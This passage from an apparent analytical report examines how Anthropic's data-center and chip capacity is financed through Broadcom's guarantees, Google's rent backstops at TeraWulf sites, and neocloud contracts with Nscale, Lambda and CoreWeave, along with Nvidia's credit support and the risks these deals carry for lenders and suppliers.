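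Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, made a similar argument on the company's June earnings call. According to Webull, he said the platform would fund chips for AI developers "who otherwise might have difficulty getting access to our technology". Anthropic gets its chips sooner, and Broadcom makes a sale it might otherwise have lost or had to finance itself.

It also makes sense for Broadcom to carry some of the risk, because it knows more than a bank about how long its chips will remain useful and can afford a loss more easily than a small cloud company can. In the quarter to 3 May 2026, its operations generated $10.5 billion in cash. Its chip business made an operating profit of about 62 cents on each dollar of sales, so Broadcom could pay out on part of a guarantee and still profit from the original sale. But racks probably earn a lower margin, because they contain more parts from other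 companies.

### The case against

Broadcom is guaranteeing the payments that make its own sales possible. It generally records revenue when it delivers its products, but the guarantee can last another five years, so losses could appear long after the sales, as they did for the telecoms equipment makers. If Broadcom charges too little or nothing for the guarantee, it is in effect giving a discount that doesn't appear in the price of the chips.

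The guarantees are also most likely to cost Broadcom money when its own business is weak. If demand for AI fell far enough for Anthropic to miss its rent, Broadcom would probably sell fewer new chips, and used ones would sell for less. TPUs could be especially hard to resell, since fewer companies have software built for them than for Nvidia's chips. By May 2026, Broadcom had also committed to buy $128.1 billion of supplies, mainly inventory, nearly all due in its 2027 and 2028 financial years. It might have to pay for those supplies and pay out on the guarantees at the same time.

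The two guarantees would total about $72.5 billion if both reached their maximum at once. That is more than three times the $19.6 billion of cash Broadcom held in May, when it also had about $65 billion of debt. It equals about 21 months of Broadcom's operating cash flow at the latest quarterly rate. Broadcom could probably survive a large loss on these deals, especially since the chips would still be worth something.

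Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom made several deals of this kind in a short time, according to Reuters. The October deal came less than five months after the first. At the June price, 20 GW of chips would cost up to $700 billion, and guarantees covering the same share as in June would reach about $580 billion. Broadcom can't plausibly guarantee that much, so later vehicles will need lenders willing to rely more on the AI developers.

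Those lenders can inspect the private loan documents, but shareholders and other outsiders have much less information. Anthropic removed the price of each chip pod, a large group of connected TPUs, from the public copies of its contracts, so outsiders can't easily judge how much value the chips can lose before the lenders need Broadcom's help. Cape Fear Advisors had to work out the June vehicle's debt from four other companies' filings, and Broadcom does not name Anthropic in its description of the guarantee.

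## Data-center owners, power contracts and Google's guarantees

Broadcom's guarantees help pay for chips, which also need buildings and enough electricity to run. Anthropic rents the buildings too, and their owners borrow most of the construction cost. At several sites, Google has promised to cover the rent if the tenant doesn't pay.

### Anthropic Direct

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic secures buildings first and orders many of the chips later, partly because power takes a long time to arrange. New overhead lines can take years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic can also choose the chips late because it runs its models on four chip families: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and AMD's GPUs.

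The first Anthropic Direct site opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic names Fluidstack USA I Inc. as a provider of development and operations services for such sites. Fluidstack is the neocloud whose sites were due to receive the first chips from Broadcom's June vehicle. It has worked with Anthropic on buildings since at least November 2025, when Anthropic announced "a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure", starting with Fluidstack sites in Texas and New York. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called it the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly.

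Anthropic buys little property or equipment itself, so most of the $50 billion "investment" must be other companies' money, which Anthropic will repay through rent and fees. The sites, which the headline on Forlini's article calls Anthropic's "own data centers", are its own only in the sense that nobody else uses them.

Fluidstack was a financially weak tenant for a project of that scale. It had raised about $25 million in funding and had a credit line of more than $10 billion, according to reports collected in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to spend $50B on US data center infrastructure* (2025). A landlord about to spend billions on a building would want a stronger guarantee of rent than Fluidstack could give, so Google provided one.

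Former bitcoin miners, which own sites with large power connections but have little cash, have done much of the building for Anthropic so far. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a landlord with more money, Theseus Infrastructure, which will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic on long contracts. Macquarie (2026) said that funds it manages will own Theseus together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

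### How a former smelter in Kentucky gets its money

TeraWulf is one of these miners. On 6 July 2026 its subsidiary Raylan Data LLC leased a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, to Anthropic for 20 years, over which TeraWulf expects about $19 billion of revenue. The campus, called Justified Data, will supply about 401 MW of "critical IT load", meaning power for the computers, excluding cooling and lighting. In a filing that day, cited by Cape Fear Advisors, TeraWulf said it expected delivery between late 2027 and early 2028.

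TeraWulf started spending well before it had a tenant. In March, Raylan Data took out a $500 million bridge loan, a short-term loan to be replaced by permanent financing. Cahill (2026), the law firm that advised the loan's arranger, gives its term as 364 days. In April, TeraWulf sold about $1.04 billion of new shares at $19 each to build at Hawesville and repay bridge debt, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). If TeraWulf had found no tenant, its shareholders would have taken the first loss.

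The lease allowed TeraWulf to borrow much more. Within days it was seeking about $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *TeraWulf Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build Data Center for Anthropic* (Oladimeji, 2026). On 4 November TeraWulf announced Google's credit support and a contract with the engineering company Fluor to build three data-center buildings. By early December it was preparing to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds through Morgan Stanley and to add about $1 billion of its own equity.

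Those last figures come from the Financial Times, as cited in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal says the earlier figure of $3.5 billion covered only the first phases, so the increase doesn't show how quickly AI infrastructure costs are climbing, although Faisal reads it that way. Together the bonds and equity come to about $15 million per megawatt, and debt would pay for five-sixths of the total.

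The bonds had no interest rate or credit rating as of 4 December. TeraWulf's chief financial officer, Patrick Fleury, pointed to a yield of about 7% on the company's first project bond, which carries a 7.75% coupon. At 7% to 7.75%, interest on $5 billion would be $350 million to $388 million a year. TeraWulf's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $45 million. Bondholders would therefore rely almost completely on Anthropic's rent, which averages $950 million a year.

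Interest on the bonds starts before the rent does. TeraWulf expects the first capacity in the second half of 2027, and Fluor is due to hand over the last building by the second quarter of 2028, slightly later than suggested in the July filing. Eighteen months of interest at 7.5% would be about $560 million, so some of the $6 billion will probably have to go to bondholders during construction.

### What Google guarantees, and what it gets

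According to Faisal, Google's backstop in Kentucky takes effect only once the last data hall is running, and it ends after Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months. The backstop therefore doesn't protect bondholders if Fluor finishes late or TeraWulf runs out of money during construction.

TeraWulf expects Anthropic to meet the rating condition in 2028. If TeraWulf is right about both dates, the guarantee could be in force for only a few months, but Google could be liable for Anthropic's rent for many years if Anthropic never gets the rating. 金融界's *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026) quotes Fleury saying that investment-grade support has already improved TeraWulf's borrowing terms, which suggests that lenders see some chance that Anthropic will never get the rating.

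In return, Google receives fees from both Anthropic and TeraWulf. It gets no TeraWulf shares, and the reported terms give it no right to take over the halls if Anthropic defaults. Such a right would let Google use the computing space it was paying for. Broadcom has a comparable right under its June guarantee.

Google was paid differently at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's campus in New York State. Fluidstack is the tenant, and Anthropic uses some of the capacity through it, according to Oladimeji. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack* records that Google agreed to guarantee $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's rent and received warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf. Warrants are rights to buy shares at a set price, and Faisal calls these penny warrants, meaning that Google pays almost nothing for the shares. TeraWulf's market value was $5.84 billion in early November, so a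 14% stake would be worth roughly $820 million, about a quarter of the rent Google guaranteed. New share issues since then have probably diluted the stake.

A third backstop supports a campus in Abernathy, Texas, which TeraWulf and Fluidstack developed together. Paul, Weiss gives the lease terms in *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack* and the bond terms in *TeraWulf Joint Venture Completes $1.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2025). In July 2026 TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1% share of the project to a group led by Fluidstack.

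| Site | Tenant | Initial term | Expected revenue | Google's backstop | Bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion at 7.75%, due 2030 |
| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack | 25 years | $9.5 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion at 7.25%, due 2030 |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | Anthropic | 20 years | About $19 billion | Anthropic's rent, until it has a strong rating | About $5 billion planned |

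At both Fluidstack sites, Google's backstop equals the amount of the bonds. The backstop is 48% of expected revenue at Lake Mariner but only 14% at Abernathy, so Google seems to have sized it to protect the lenders, not the landlord's profit. If Google's backstop in Kentucky also matched the bonds, its maximum exposure there would be around $5 billion.

The Lake Mariner bonds also show the limits of a Google backstop. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Plans Record $3.2B Notes Offering to Fund AI Data Center Expansion* (2025) reports that bondholders have a first claim on nearly all the assets of the TeraWulf subsidiary that issued the debt, including shares in its own subsidiaries. Investors ordered more than $10 billion of the bonds. However, Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reports that Moody's and Fitch rated them Ba2 and BB, two notches below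 investment grade. This is probably because Google promised to cover rent, which a data center doesn't earn while it is still being built.

Hut 8 had a stronger tenant at the Texas site that Lambda is to use for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) quotes Hut 8 calling the tenant, reportedly Nvidia, a "high-investment-grade company". Hut 8 then sold $4.25 billion of investment-grade bonds (Hut 8, 2026). That building also had to be constructed, so construction risk alone doesn't lead to a junk rating. Rating agencies seem to give more weight to a highly rated tenant that signs the lease itself than to a highly rated guarantor backing a weak tenant.

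### Riot charges nearly the same rent

In August 2026 Riot Platforms, also a bitcoin miner, leased out 191 MW at its campus in Rockdale, Texas, for 20 years. Riot called the tenant a "leading frontier AI lab", and Bloomberg's sources identified it as Anthropic, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Signs $9.1 Billion, 20-Year Compute Deal With Riot Platforms* (2026). The first 96 MW is due in December 2027.

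Riot expects $9.1 billion over the initial term, or $2.38 million per megawatt per year, compared with $2.37 million for TeraWulf's Kentucky lease. The two landlords, in different states, agreed to almost the same price within five weeks of each other, so it was probably close to the market rate for a large site with power, leased to a tenant with Anthropic's credit.

The average hides a rising rent. The lease runs to June 2048 and has two five-year extension options, which would take the total to $16.1 billion, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*. The ten extra years would therefore cost $7.0 billion, compared with $9.1 billion for the first 20. Those numbers fit a rent that rises by 3% every year. (Hut 8's published totals imply the same rate.)

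If TeraWulf's rent also rises by 3% a year, Anthropic would pay about $707 million in the first full year, compared with an average of $950 million a year. This first-year rent would be 1.8 times the interest on $5 billion of bonds at 7.75%, before TeraWulf's running costs and any repayment of principal. That is still a reasonable margin, though much smaller than the one based on average rent.

The two leases total about $28 billion, or 3% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments, but they are very large for the landlords. When TeraWulf announced Google's support, its Kentucky lease was worth more than three times the company's market value.

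### What a credit rating would change

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts. Anthropic got its first known rating in June 2026, when KBRA rated it BB+, the highest grade below investment grade. The rating became public in October, when the Financial Times obtained the documents. According to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, KBRA saw revenue, adjusted operating income and Anthropic's own second-quarter forecast, but not free cash flow, and used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model.

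KBRA is smaller than Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the three agencies many large investors look to. Bankers have pressed for quick investment-grade ratings for both Anthropic and OpenAI (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*). Blackstone, which invested in both of Broadcom's vehicles, at first expected Anthropic to receive an investment-grade rating after its flotation, but told its own investors in October that the rating might be lower (EconoTimes, 2026). In late November, fund managers were expecting a BB rating, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026).

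Rating agencies usually treat long leases much like debt, which helps explain a BB rating that looks harsh for a company with about $250 billion of cash and short-term investments and hardly any conventional debt. Anthropic has promised to pay several times its cash, mostly to suppliers it can't easily leave, and its own customers are fairly free to switch. Every lease it signs to secure more computing also adds to the obligations that make a strong rating harder to get.

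In the Kentucky deal, Google's guarantee ends, and presumably the fees for it do too, once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months. "Strong" probably means above BBB–, the lowest investment grade, so Anthropic may need a rating several notches higher than its BB+ from KBRA. If the guarantee ends permanently, bondholders would have no support from Google after a later downgrade of Anthropic.

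A better rating would also bring in insurers and pension funds as lenders and lower the interest rate. Each percentage point of interest on $5 billion is $50 million a year, about 7% of the first full year's rent. TeraWulf would probably keep most of the saving on this lease, since the two companies agreed on the rent in July and the $19 billion total hasn't changed. Anthropic would benefit more on future leases, where it could bargain for lower rent and go without a paid guarantor.

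The rating will matter again when the bonds mature. TeraWulf repays some of the Lake Mariner principal every six months, but those bonds run for only five years. If the Kentucky bonds also run for five years, Anthropic would have paid roughly $2.7 billion in rent by the end of 2031, and TeraWulf would have owed about $1.9 billion in interest. TeraWulf would then have to refinance around $4 billion. Lenders would consider how Anthropic's business was doing in 2031, with 16 years left on the lease.

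### Power for twenty years

Prices in Anthropic's 20-year power and data-center agreements rise annually. Global Data Center Hub reports that the agreements include take-or-pay payments and pass fuel costs to Anthropic without a cap. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators, and Anthropic will pay for that fuel too.

If gas rose from $4 to $8 per million British thermal units (MMBtu), the uncapped fuel bill for a 400 MW gas plant running all year would rise by about $112 million. That is about a sixth of the estimated first-year rent on a site the size of the Kentucky campus. The estimate assumes the plant burns 8 MMBtu per megawatt-hour, a typical rate for a fairly efficient plant, or about 28 million MMBtu a year. Anthropic could absorb the increase at one site, but the risk is larger if it runs many gas-powered sites, because the price would rise at all of them together.

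Anthropic also gains if gas gets cheaper, and a fixed price might cost it more, because a developer promising one for 20 years would have to guess the price of gas in the 2040s and charge for the risk of being wrong. Global Data Center Hub argues that the take-or-pay and fuel terms are why developers can finance power for Anthropic at all. That seems right for plants built mainly for one customer, since lenders know that someone will cover both the construction cost and the gas.

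Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a US colocation provider's contract to buy power. A colocation provider rents out space and electricity for customers' computers. If the provider doesn't pay the power company, Anthropic has to, up to that limit. Anthropic is therefore lending its credit to a smaller business, even though its own rent needs Google's backing. The guarantee is equal to about 0.2% of Anthropic's cash.

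Anthropic has also publicly committed, with no stated limit, to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause, including the cost of new grid equipment. How much it owes will depend heavily on who calculates it, because electricity prices rise for many reasons and a utility can't easily isolate one customer's effect.

### Twenty-year sites and five-year chips

Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom last five years, so a building leased for 20 years will need about four sets of chips. Anthropic hasn't ordered most of those sets, and nobody knows what they will cost or how much power and cooling each rack will need, but it must pay rent on the building either way. Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf* points out that the Kentucky deal assumes Anthropic will still exist, and be much larger, in 20 years.

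The chips cost far more than the building. At Nscale's planned Monarch campus in West Virginia, where Anthropic is to be a customer, processors account for $47 billion of an estimated $71 billion cost, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. The campus is designed for 1.35 GW, which works out to about $35 million of chips per megawatt. At that price, filling the Kentucky campus would take about $14 billion of chips. Buying four sets over 20 years would cost $56 billion, three times the rent on the buildings for that period.

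The best argument for Anthropic Direct is that buildings cost much less to rent than chips. On the terms used earlier for a lease on chips with no residual value, $14 billion of chips would cost about $3.4 billion a year to rent, while the Kentucky buildings would cost about $0.7 billion. If Anthropic secures a building and then finds it doesn't need the chips, it wastes about a fifth as much rent as it would on idle chips. Without a building, it has to rent at short notice when it does need chips, as it did in the third quarter of 2026.

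Landlords and their lenders have a different reason not to worry too much about the mismatch. A building with a large power connection can take new chips or a new tenant. The grid connection at Hawesville used to serve a Century Aluminum smelter that reportedly drew about 480 MW around the clock, and TeraWulf took over the substations and transmission links, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. In West Virginia, Anthropic took on the Monarch project after Microsoft withdrew from a letter of intent.

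Neither case shows what would happen in a slump. Microsoft had not signed a lease, and Nscale was looking for a replacement when AI developers were competing for any site with power. A landlord that lost Anthropic in a slump might be looking for a new tenant at the same time as several other landlords. Refitting also costs money, since newer racks can need heavier cooling and electrical equipment than the building has.

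Repaying $5 billion in equal installments over 20 years at 7.75% takes about $500 million a year. To cover that, a new tenant would have to pay 71% of the estimated first-year rent, and more to cover running costs and any refit. At a 30% discount, TeraWulf would therefore struggle to make the Kentucky campus's debt payments, unless it had already repaid part of the debt or kept some of Anthropic's earlier rent in reserve.

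Power plants are harder to reuse than buildings. Global Data Center Hub argues that a gas plant built for Anthropic's sites has no fallback if Anthropic stops paying. This is fair for generators that serve a single campus and can't export their power, because their owner would have no buyer until the landlord found a new tenant. It is too strong for a plant with a grid connection, which can sell electricity to others, perhaps at a lower price.

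## Cloud companies that must borrow to serve Anthropic

In Kentucky, Anthropic rents a building and has to fill it with chips. It can also pay a neocloud for ready-to-use computing, in which case the neocloud has to secure the building, power, chips and financing. Nscale and Lambda have signed contracts of this kind with Anthropic worth about $80 billion in total. In November 2026, Nscale still had to raise at least $30 billion before it could deliver the computing.

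A supplier has fewer responsibilities under a direct chip lease. The vehicle in Broadcom's June deal, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identifies as AI XPV Platform, only has to finance and own the chips. Anthropic arranges the buildings and operators separately, so Anthropic bears most of the risk if a building is late. Under a contract for finished computing, Anthropic generally pays only for what the supplier delivers, and the supplier has to deal with late builders and reluctant lenders.

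Finished computing costs about seven times as much per megawatt as a building alone:

| What Anthropic gets | Total | Term | Power | Average per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building only, from TeraWulf | About $19 billion | 20 years | 401 MW | $2.4 million |
| Finished computing, from Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 6 years | About 460 MW | $16.2 million |
| Finished computing, from Lambda | About $35 billion | 6 years | About 350 MW | $16.7 million |

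Chips account for most of the difference. On the earlier terms for a chip lease with no residual value, chips would add about $8.5 million per megawatt per year to the price of the building. That leaves more than $5 million for electricity, staff, the neocloud's borrowing costs and its profit. This estimate is rough because the newest chips may cost more.

*What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) argues that companies rent from neoclouds mainly to get computing capacity sooner. In April 2023, Amazon asked a Mississippi utility for power within about 20 months, but large transformers could take 48 months to arrive. A new state law saved about a year, which left a gap of about 16 months. A company that can't wait that long has to rent from someone whose building is already finished. This explains CoreWeave's business well, but not Anthropic's contracts with Nscale and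 Lambda, which depend on buildings that are still under construction. Those contracts give Anthropic a site with power and a supplier that carries the construction risk.

### Nscale's $45 billion contract

Nscale launched in 2024 and is based in London. Aker, a Norwegian investment company that owns part of Nscale, announced Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract in August 2026 without naming the customer. Reuters identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*.

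Anthropic agreed to spend about $45 billion over six years on computing capacity from Nscale, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. Anthropic will use the first of three planned buildings at the Monarch campus in West Virginia. The building will have about 460 MW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and should open in late 2027. Nscale valued the contract at "up to" about $44.6 billion in its IPO filing, according to Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, so the commonly reported $45 billion is a rounded maximum.

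Microsoft and Google both declined the capacity before Anthropic took it, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). Their decisions may be weak evidence about the site's quality, since both companies build their own data centers and Anthropic was shorter of computing than either.

Nscale has to build a power supply as well as a data center. In March, Nscale (2026) described Monarch as a microgrid (a local power network with its own generators) that could eventually supply more than 8 GW.

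Nscale disclosed in its September filing for a stock market listing that it had no binding financing for the infrastructure it needs to serve Anthropic. Its contract obliges it to use "best efforts" to get the money, which generally means it must try seriously but doesn't automatically breach the contract if lenders turn it down. Anthropic might therefore have no claim for damages if the project failed for lack of money.

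Nscale amended the filing on 12 November, and Dina reports that the Anthropic project needs at least $30 billion more. This is a huge sum for a company of Nscale's size:

- Its revenue was $307.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, and its net loss was $1.69 billion.
- Its debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September.
- It had $105.8 billion of signed contracts, but only $6.4 billion of them were active.

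The Anthropic contract alone would bring in an average of $7.4 billion a year, about 18 times Nscale's annualized revenue based on nine months of results. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* describes an earlier private-credit loan, which was less than a twentieth of what Nscale needs now.

The $30 billion is also more than the earlier estimate of $71 billion for the whole campus would suggest. The first building accounts for about a third of the planned 1.35 GW, and a third of $71 billion is about $24 billion. Costs may have risen, or the $30 billion may cover more than a third of the shared costs, such as the power plant.

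### Can the contract repay $30 billion?

Suppose Nscale borrowed the whole $30 billion and repaid it in six equal annual payments while Anthropic was a customer. At 6%, about the rate IREN paid on a loan backed by Microsoft, the payments would be $6.1 billion a year. That would leave $1.3 billion of Anthropic's average annual payment for electricity, staff and repairs. At 9%, closer to the rate Cape Fear Advisors give for CoreWeave's recent borrowing, the payments would be $6.7 billion a year, leaving about $0.7 billion.

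The contract could therefore repay the debt, but with little room for delays or extra costs. The building and power plant should last much longer than six years, so lenders might allow more time to repay the part of the debt that pays for them, which would make the yearly payments smaller than in this example. But the example also ignores interest during construction, which would add to the cost.

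Lenders are also unlikely to provide all the money. If they covered five-sixths, the share TeraWulf plans to borrow in Kentucky, Nscale would need $5 billion from shareholders. That is more than the $3.36 billion it agreed to raise through convertible notes in September.

*Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic can leave the contract if the financing isn't in place by a set deadline. This makes the contract awkward to borrow against, because lenders want a customer that has to pay, but Anthropic isn't bound to stay in the contract until the lenders have committed. Companies usually get around this by completing the loan and meeting the contract's conditions at the same time.

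Anthropic could also help Nscale by prepaying part of their contract. Microsoft prepaid 20% of its contract with IREN. The same share of Anthropic's contract with Nscale would be $8.9 billion, a small part of Anthropic's roughly $250 billion of cash and short-term investments. But Anthropic would then take on some of the construction risk it is paying Nscale to bear.

### Nvidia's talks to guarantee the building

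On 29 October, The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of Nscale's debt on the 460 MW building. Nvidia and Nscale had not signed the deal, and its terms could still change. Bloomberg confirmed the talks and said the support would help cover the campus's electricity and construction costs.

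Under the proposal, Nvidia would guarantee the residual value of the building, but not of the chips. Dina explains that if Nscale missed its construction payments, Nvidia would run the site temporarily and help to resell and re-lease it. In *英伟达出手背书新兴云厂商*, 龙 adds that the guarantee would let Nscale borrow for the building at an investment-grade rating, and estimates that the guarantee would probably exceed $5 billion. That estimate assumes that a data-center shell with 1 GW of power costs about $12 billion, which would put the cost of Nscale's at about $5.5 billion.

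This guarantee would cover the construction period, which Google's guarantee in Kentucky does not. Nvidia would be protecting lenders while Nscale's site was unfinished and earning no income, which makes the guarantee more useful to lenders and riskier for Nvidia.

It would still cover less than a fifth of the $30 billion. Most of the rest is for chips, which Nscale would have to finance mainly on the basis of Anthropic's promise to pay.

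Nvidia and Nscale don't appear to have announced a signed guarantee since then. But Nscale's amended filing showed that Nvidia had committed $2 billion to Nscale's convertible notes, twice the amount in the first filing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Considers Billions in Credit Backing for Nscale’s Anthropic Center* (2026) reports that Nscale didn't say whether the notes would pay for the Anthropic project. Even the full $3.36 billion would cover only about a ninth of the $30 billion.

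Nscale also put off its stock market listing. It was considering listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026). Another 东方财富网 report, *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), attributes the delay to unsteady investor confidence and construction problems at Nscale's sites in Britain and Norway.

The delay makes the delivery date doubtful unless Nscale can raise most of the money before it lists. If Nscale waited until March to order the chips, they would arrive between March and September 2028, not in late 2027, given the usual wait of 12 to 18 months.

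Despite this, Anthropic and Nscale were discussing a second contract of about $45 billion for another building at Monarch, Dina reported in October. If that building cost as much as the first, Nscale would have to raise about $60 billion in total.

### Lambda and Hut 8's site in Texas

Lambda has a six-year contract with Anthropic worth about $35 billion (Kitson, *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*, 2026). Hut 8 is developing the site in Nueces County, Texas (Reuters, *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says*, CNA, 2026).

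Reports disagree about the size of the Lambda contract. *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (Tom's Guide) gives roughly 350 MW, while *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보* (정, 2026) gives 700 MW. The lower figure is much more likely because it makes Lambda's price per megawatt almost the same as Nscale's in a contract Anthropic signed a week earlier, whereas the higher figure would make it half as much.

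Nvidia reportedly leases the building from Hut 8, and Lambda will run it for Anthropic. None of the companies had commented publicly when w.media reported the deal in *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda*.

According to Anthropic's filing, $34.9 billion of the commitment ends if Lambda doesn't secure its facility lease. If Nvidia already holds the main lease, Lambda probably needs Nvidia to sublet the building or transfer the lease to it. Nvidia has good reason to agree, because it owns part of Lambda and wants to sell it the chips. Lambda's condition is therefore probably easier to meet than Nscale's, which depends on lenders with no other interest in the project.

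Hut 8 has also raised $4.25 billion for the building by selling investment-grade bonds, so much of the construction money is in place. Lambda still has to pay for the chips. Nscale's cost estimate implies a price of about $35 million per megawatt. At that price, 350 MW of chips would cost about $12 billion, roughly the valuation Lambda was reportedly seeking in its stock market listing.

### CoreWeave

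Anthropic's contract with CoreWeave is much smaller, reportedly $6.8 billion. CoreWeave is also more established, with data centers already running. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $2.58 billion, more than eight times Nscale's revenue over nine months.

CoreWeave's finances show how heavy borrowing hurts a neocloud even when it has plenty of customers. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave had an operating loss of $49 million that quarter and paid another $640 million in interest. Interest took about 25 cents of every dollar of revenue. In the same quarter, Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of 39 cents on the dollar.

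Some of CoreWeave's loss probably comes from growing quickly, since it has to pay for new sites before they earn anything. But it also has to keep borrowing to grow, and the price of its August loan suggests that Anthropic's credit doesn't get it the cheapest loans.

### How Nvidia supports neoclouds

All three of these neoclouds have Nvidia as an investor and chip supplier. Nvidia also helps them and other customers in several other ways, which expose it to different risks:

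| Form of support | Example | How Nvidia could lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Buying shares or convertible notes | $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in January 2026; $2 billion committed to Nscale's notes | The investment loses value |
| Renting back chips it has sold | $1.5 billion of contracts with Lambda | Nvidia doesn't need the computing it has to pay for |
| Leasing a building for a neocloud to use | Hut 8's Texas site, reportedly | The neocloud stops paying, and Nvidia still owes rent |
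| Guaranteeing leases or loans | Up to $105 billion for SB Energy's leases in Ohio | The company it guarantees can't pay |

Nvidia also has a team that helps neoclouds look for data-center sites with available power, according to 龙. Such sites are very scarce, and building a power supply or connecting to the grid takes a long time.

The Information's October count of more than $170 billion combines Nvidia's investments and credit support. It measures how much Nvidia has committed or could owe, not how much the company expects to lose. Despite the article's headline, the total reportedly covers other large customers as well as neoclouds.

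By late October, Nvidia had disclosed guarantees with a maximum exposure of $108.5 billion. According to EconoTimes, $105 billion of this was for the SB Energy campus, which is meant to serve OpenAI. Only $3.5 billion covered cloud companies' commitments for land, power and building shells. If the $170 billion includes the SB Energy guarantee, as seems likely, about three-fifths of it is for that one campus. Nvidia's support for Anthropic's suppliers is much smaller, though the unsigned Nscale guarantee alone would more than double the $3.5 billion.

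### Lambda's $917 million loan

In August 2026 Lambda raised a loan to buy chips from Nvidia, which is also an investor in Lambda and the customer for the capacity. *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* (Dina, 2026) describes the deal when Lambda began offering it to lenders, and it later closed at $926 million. The capacity is not for Anthropic, and the loan is separate from the one of about $1 billion that Lambda took out that month to serve Microsoft.

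Two Lambda subsidiaries borrowed the money to buy chips and other equipment for a contract with Nvidia. Morgan Stanley ran the sale of the debt. Much of the loan goes to Nvidia, because Lambda runs only Nvidia chips. Nvidia then pays Lambda for computing, and Lambda uses those payments to repay the lenders over 4.4 years. Nvidia also owns part of Lambda, so it shares in any profit.

Nvidia had already become Lambda's largest customer through two contracts reported in September 2025. The larger was worth $1.3 billion over four years for what Dina calls 10,000 servers. At about $3.70 an hour each, they are more likely to be single chips, since a server usually holds several.

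Suppose Nvidia sells Lambda $800 million of chips and agrees to pay $1.1 billion over four years to use them. Nvidia can record the $800 million sale when it delivers the chips, but it records the $1.1 billion cost gradually, so its results look better in the first year and worse in the next three. Over the four years, Nvidia pays Lambda $300 million more than Lambda paid for the chips, so it can't make money from these payments alone. It also needs to get some value from the computing or from Lambda's growth.

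The lenders have little reason to mind the arrangement, because their repayment depends mainly on Nvidia, a far safer customer than most that a neocloud can find. Orders for the debt reached nearly $2 billion before the formal sale began. The arrangement is more of a problem for investors trying to judge demand. Lambda's revenue from Nvidia is weak evidence that other companies want to rent its chips, and Nvidia's sale to Lambda partly reflects Nvidia's own spending.

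The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June about deals in which a chip maker invests in companies that then commit to buying its chips. It said the terms are "typically poorly disclosed" and that companies might pledge the same asset to more than one lender. The Lambda loan has its own borrowers, which should make it clearer which chips are pledged to which lenders, but outsiders still can't see how Nvidia and Lambda set the price of the chips or the rent.

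### Nvidia's reasons for taking the risk

Nvidia's biggest customers are becoming competitors as Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own chips. Neoclouds give Nvidia other buyers that don't develop chips. Anthropic is an especially valuable customer for Nvidia to win through neoclouds because it uses four families of chips and can shift some of its spending among them. Broadcom's guarantees have made it cheaper for Anthropic to lease Google's TPUs. If Nvidia offered no support, it could lose business to TPUs simply because its chips were harder to finance.

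The Nscale guarantee also looks favorable to Nvidia. At about $35 million per megawatt, the first Monarch building would need roughly $16 billion of processors. The $5.5 billion guarantee is about a third of that, and Nvidia's gross profit is normally well over half of its sales. If Nscale had already bought the chips, Nvidia could therefore lose the full $5.5 billion and still make money on the deal, and it would also have a building to sell or lease.

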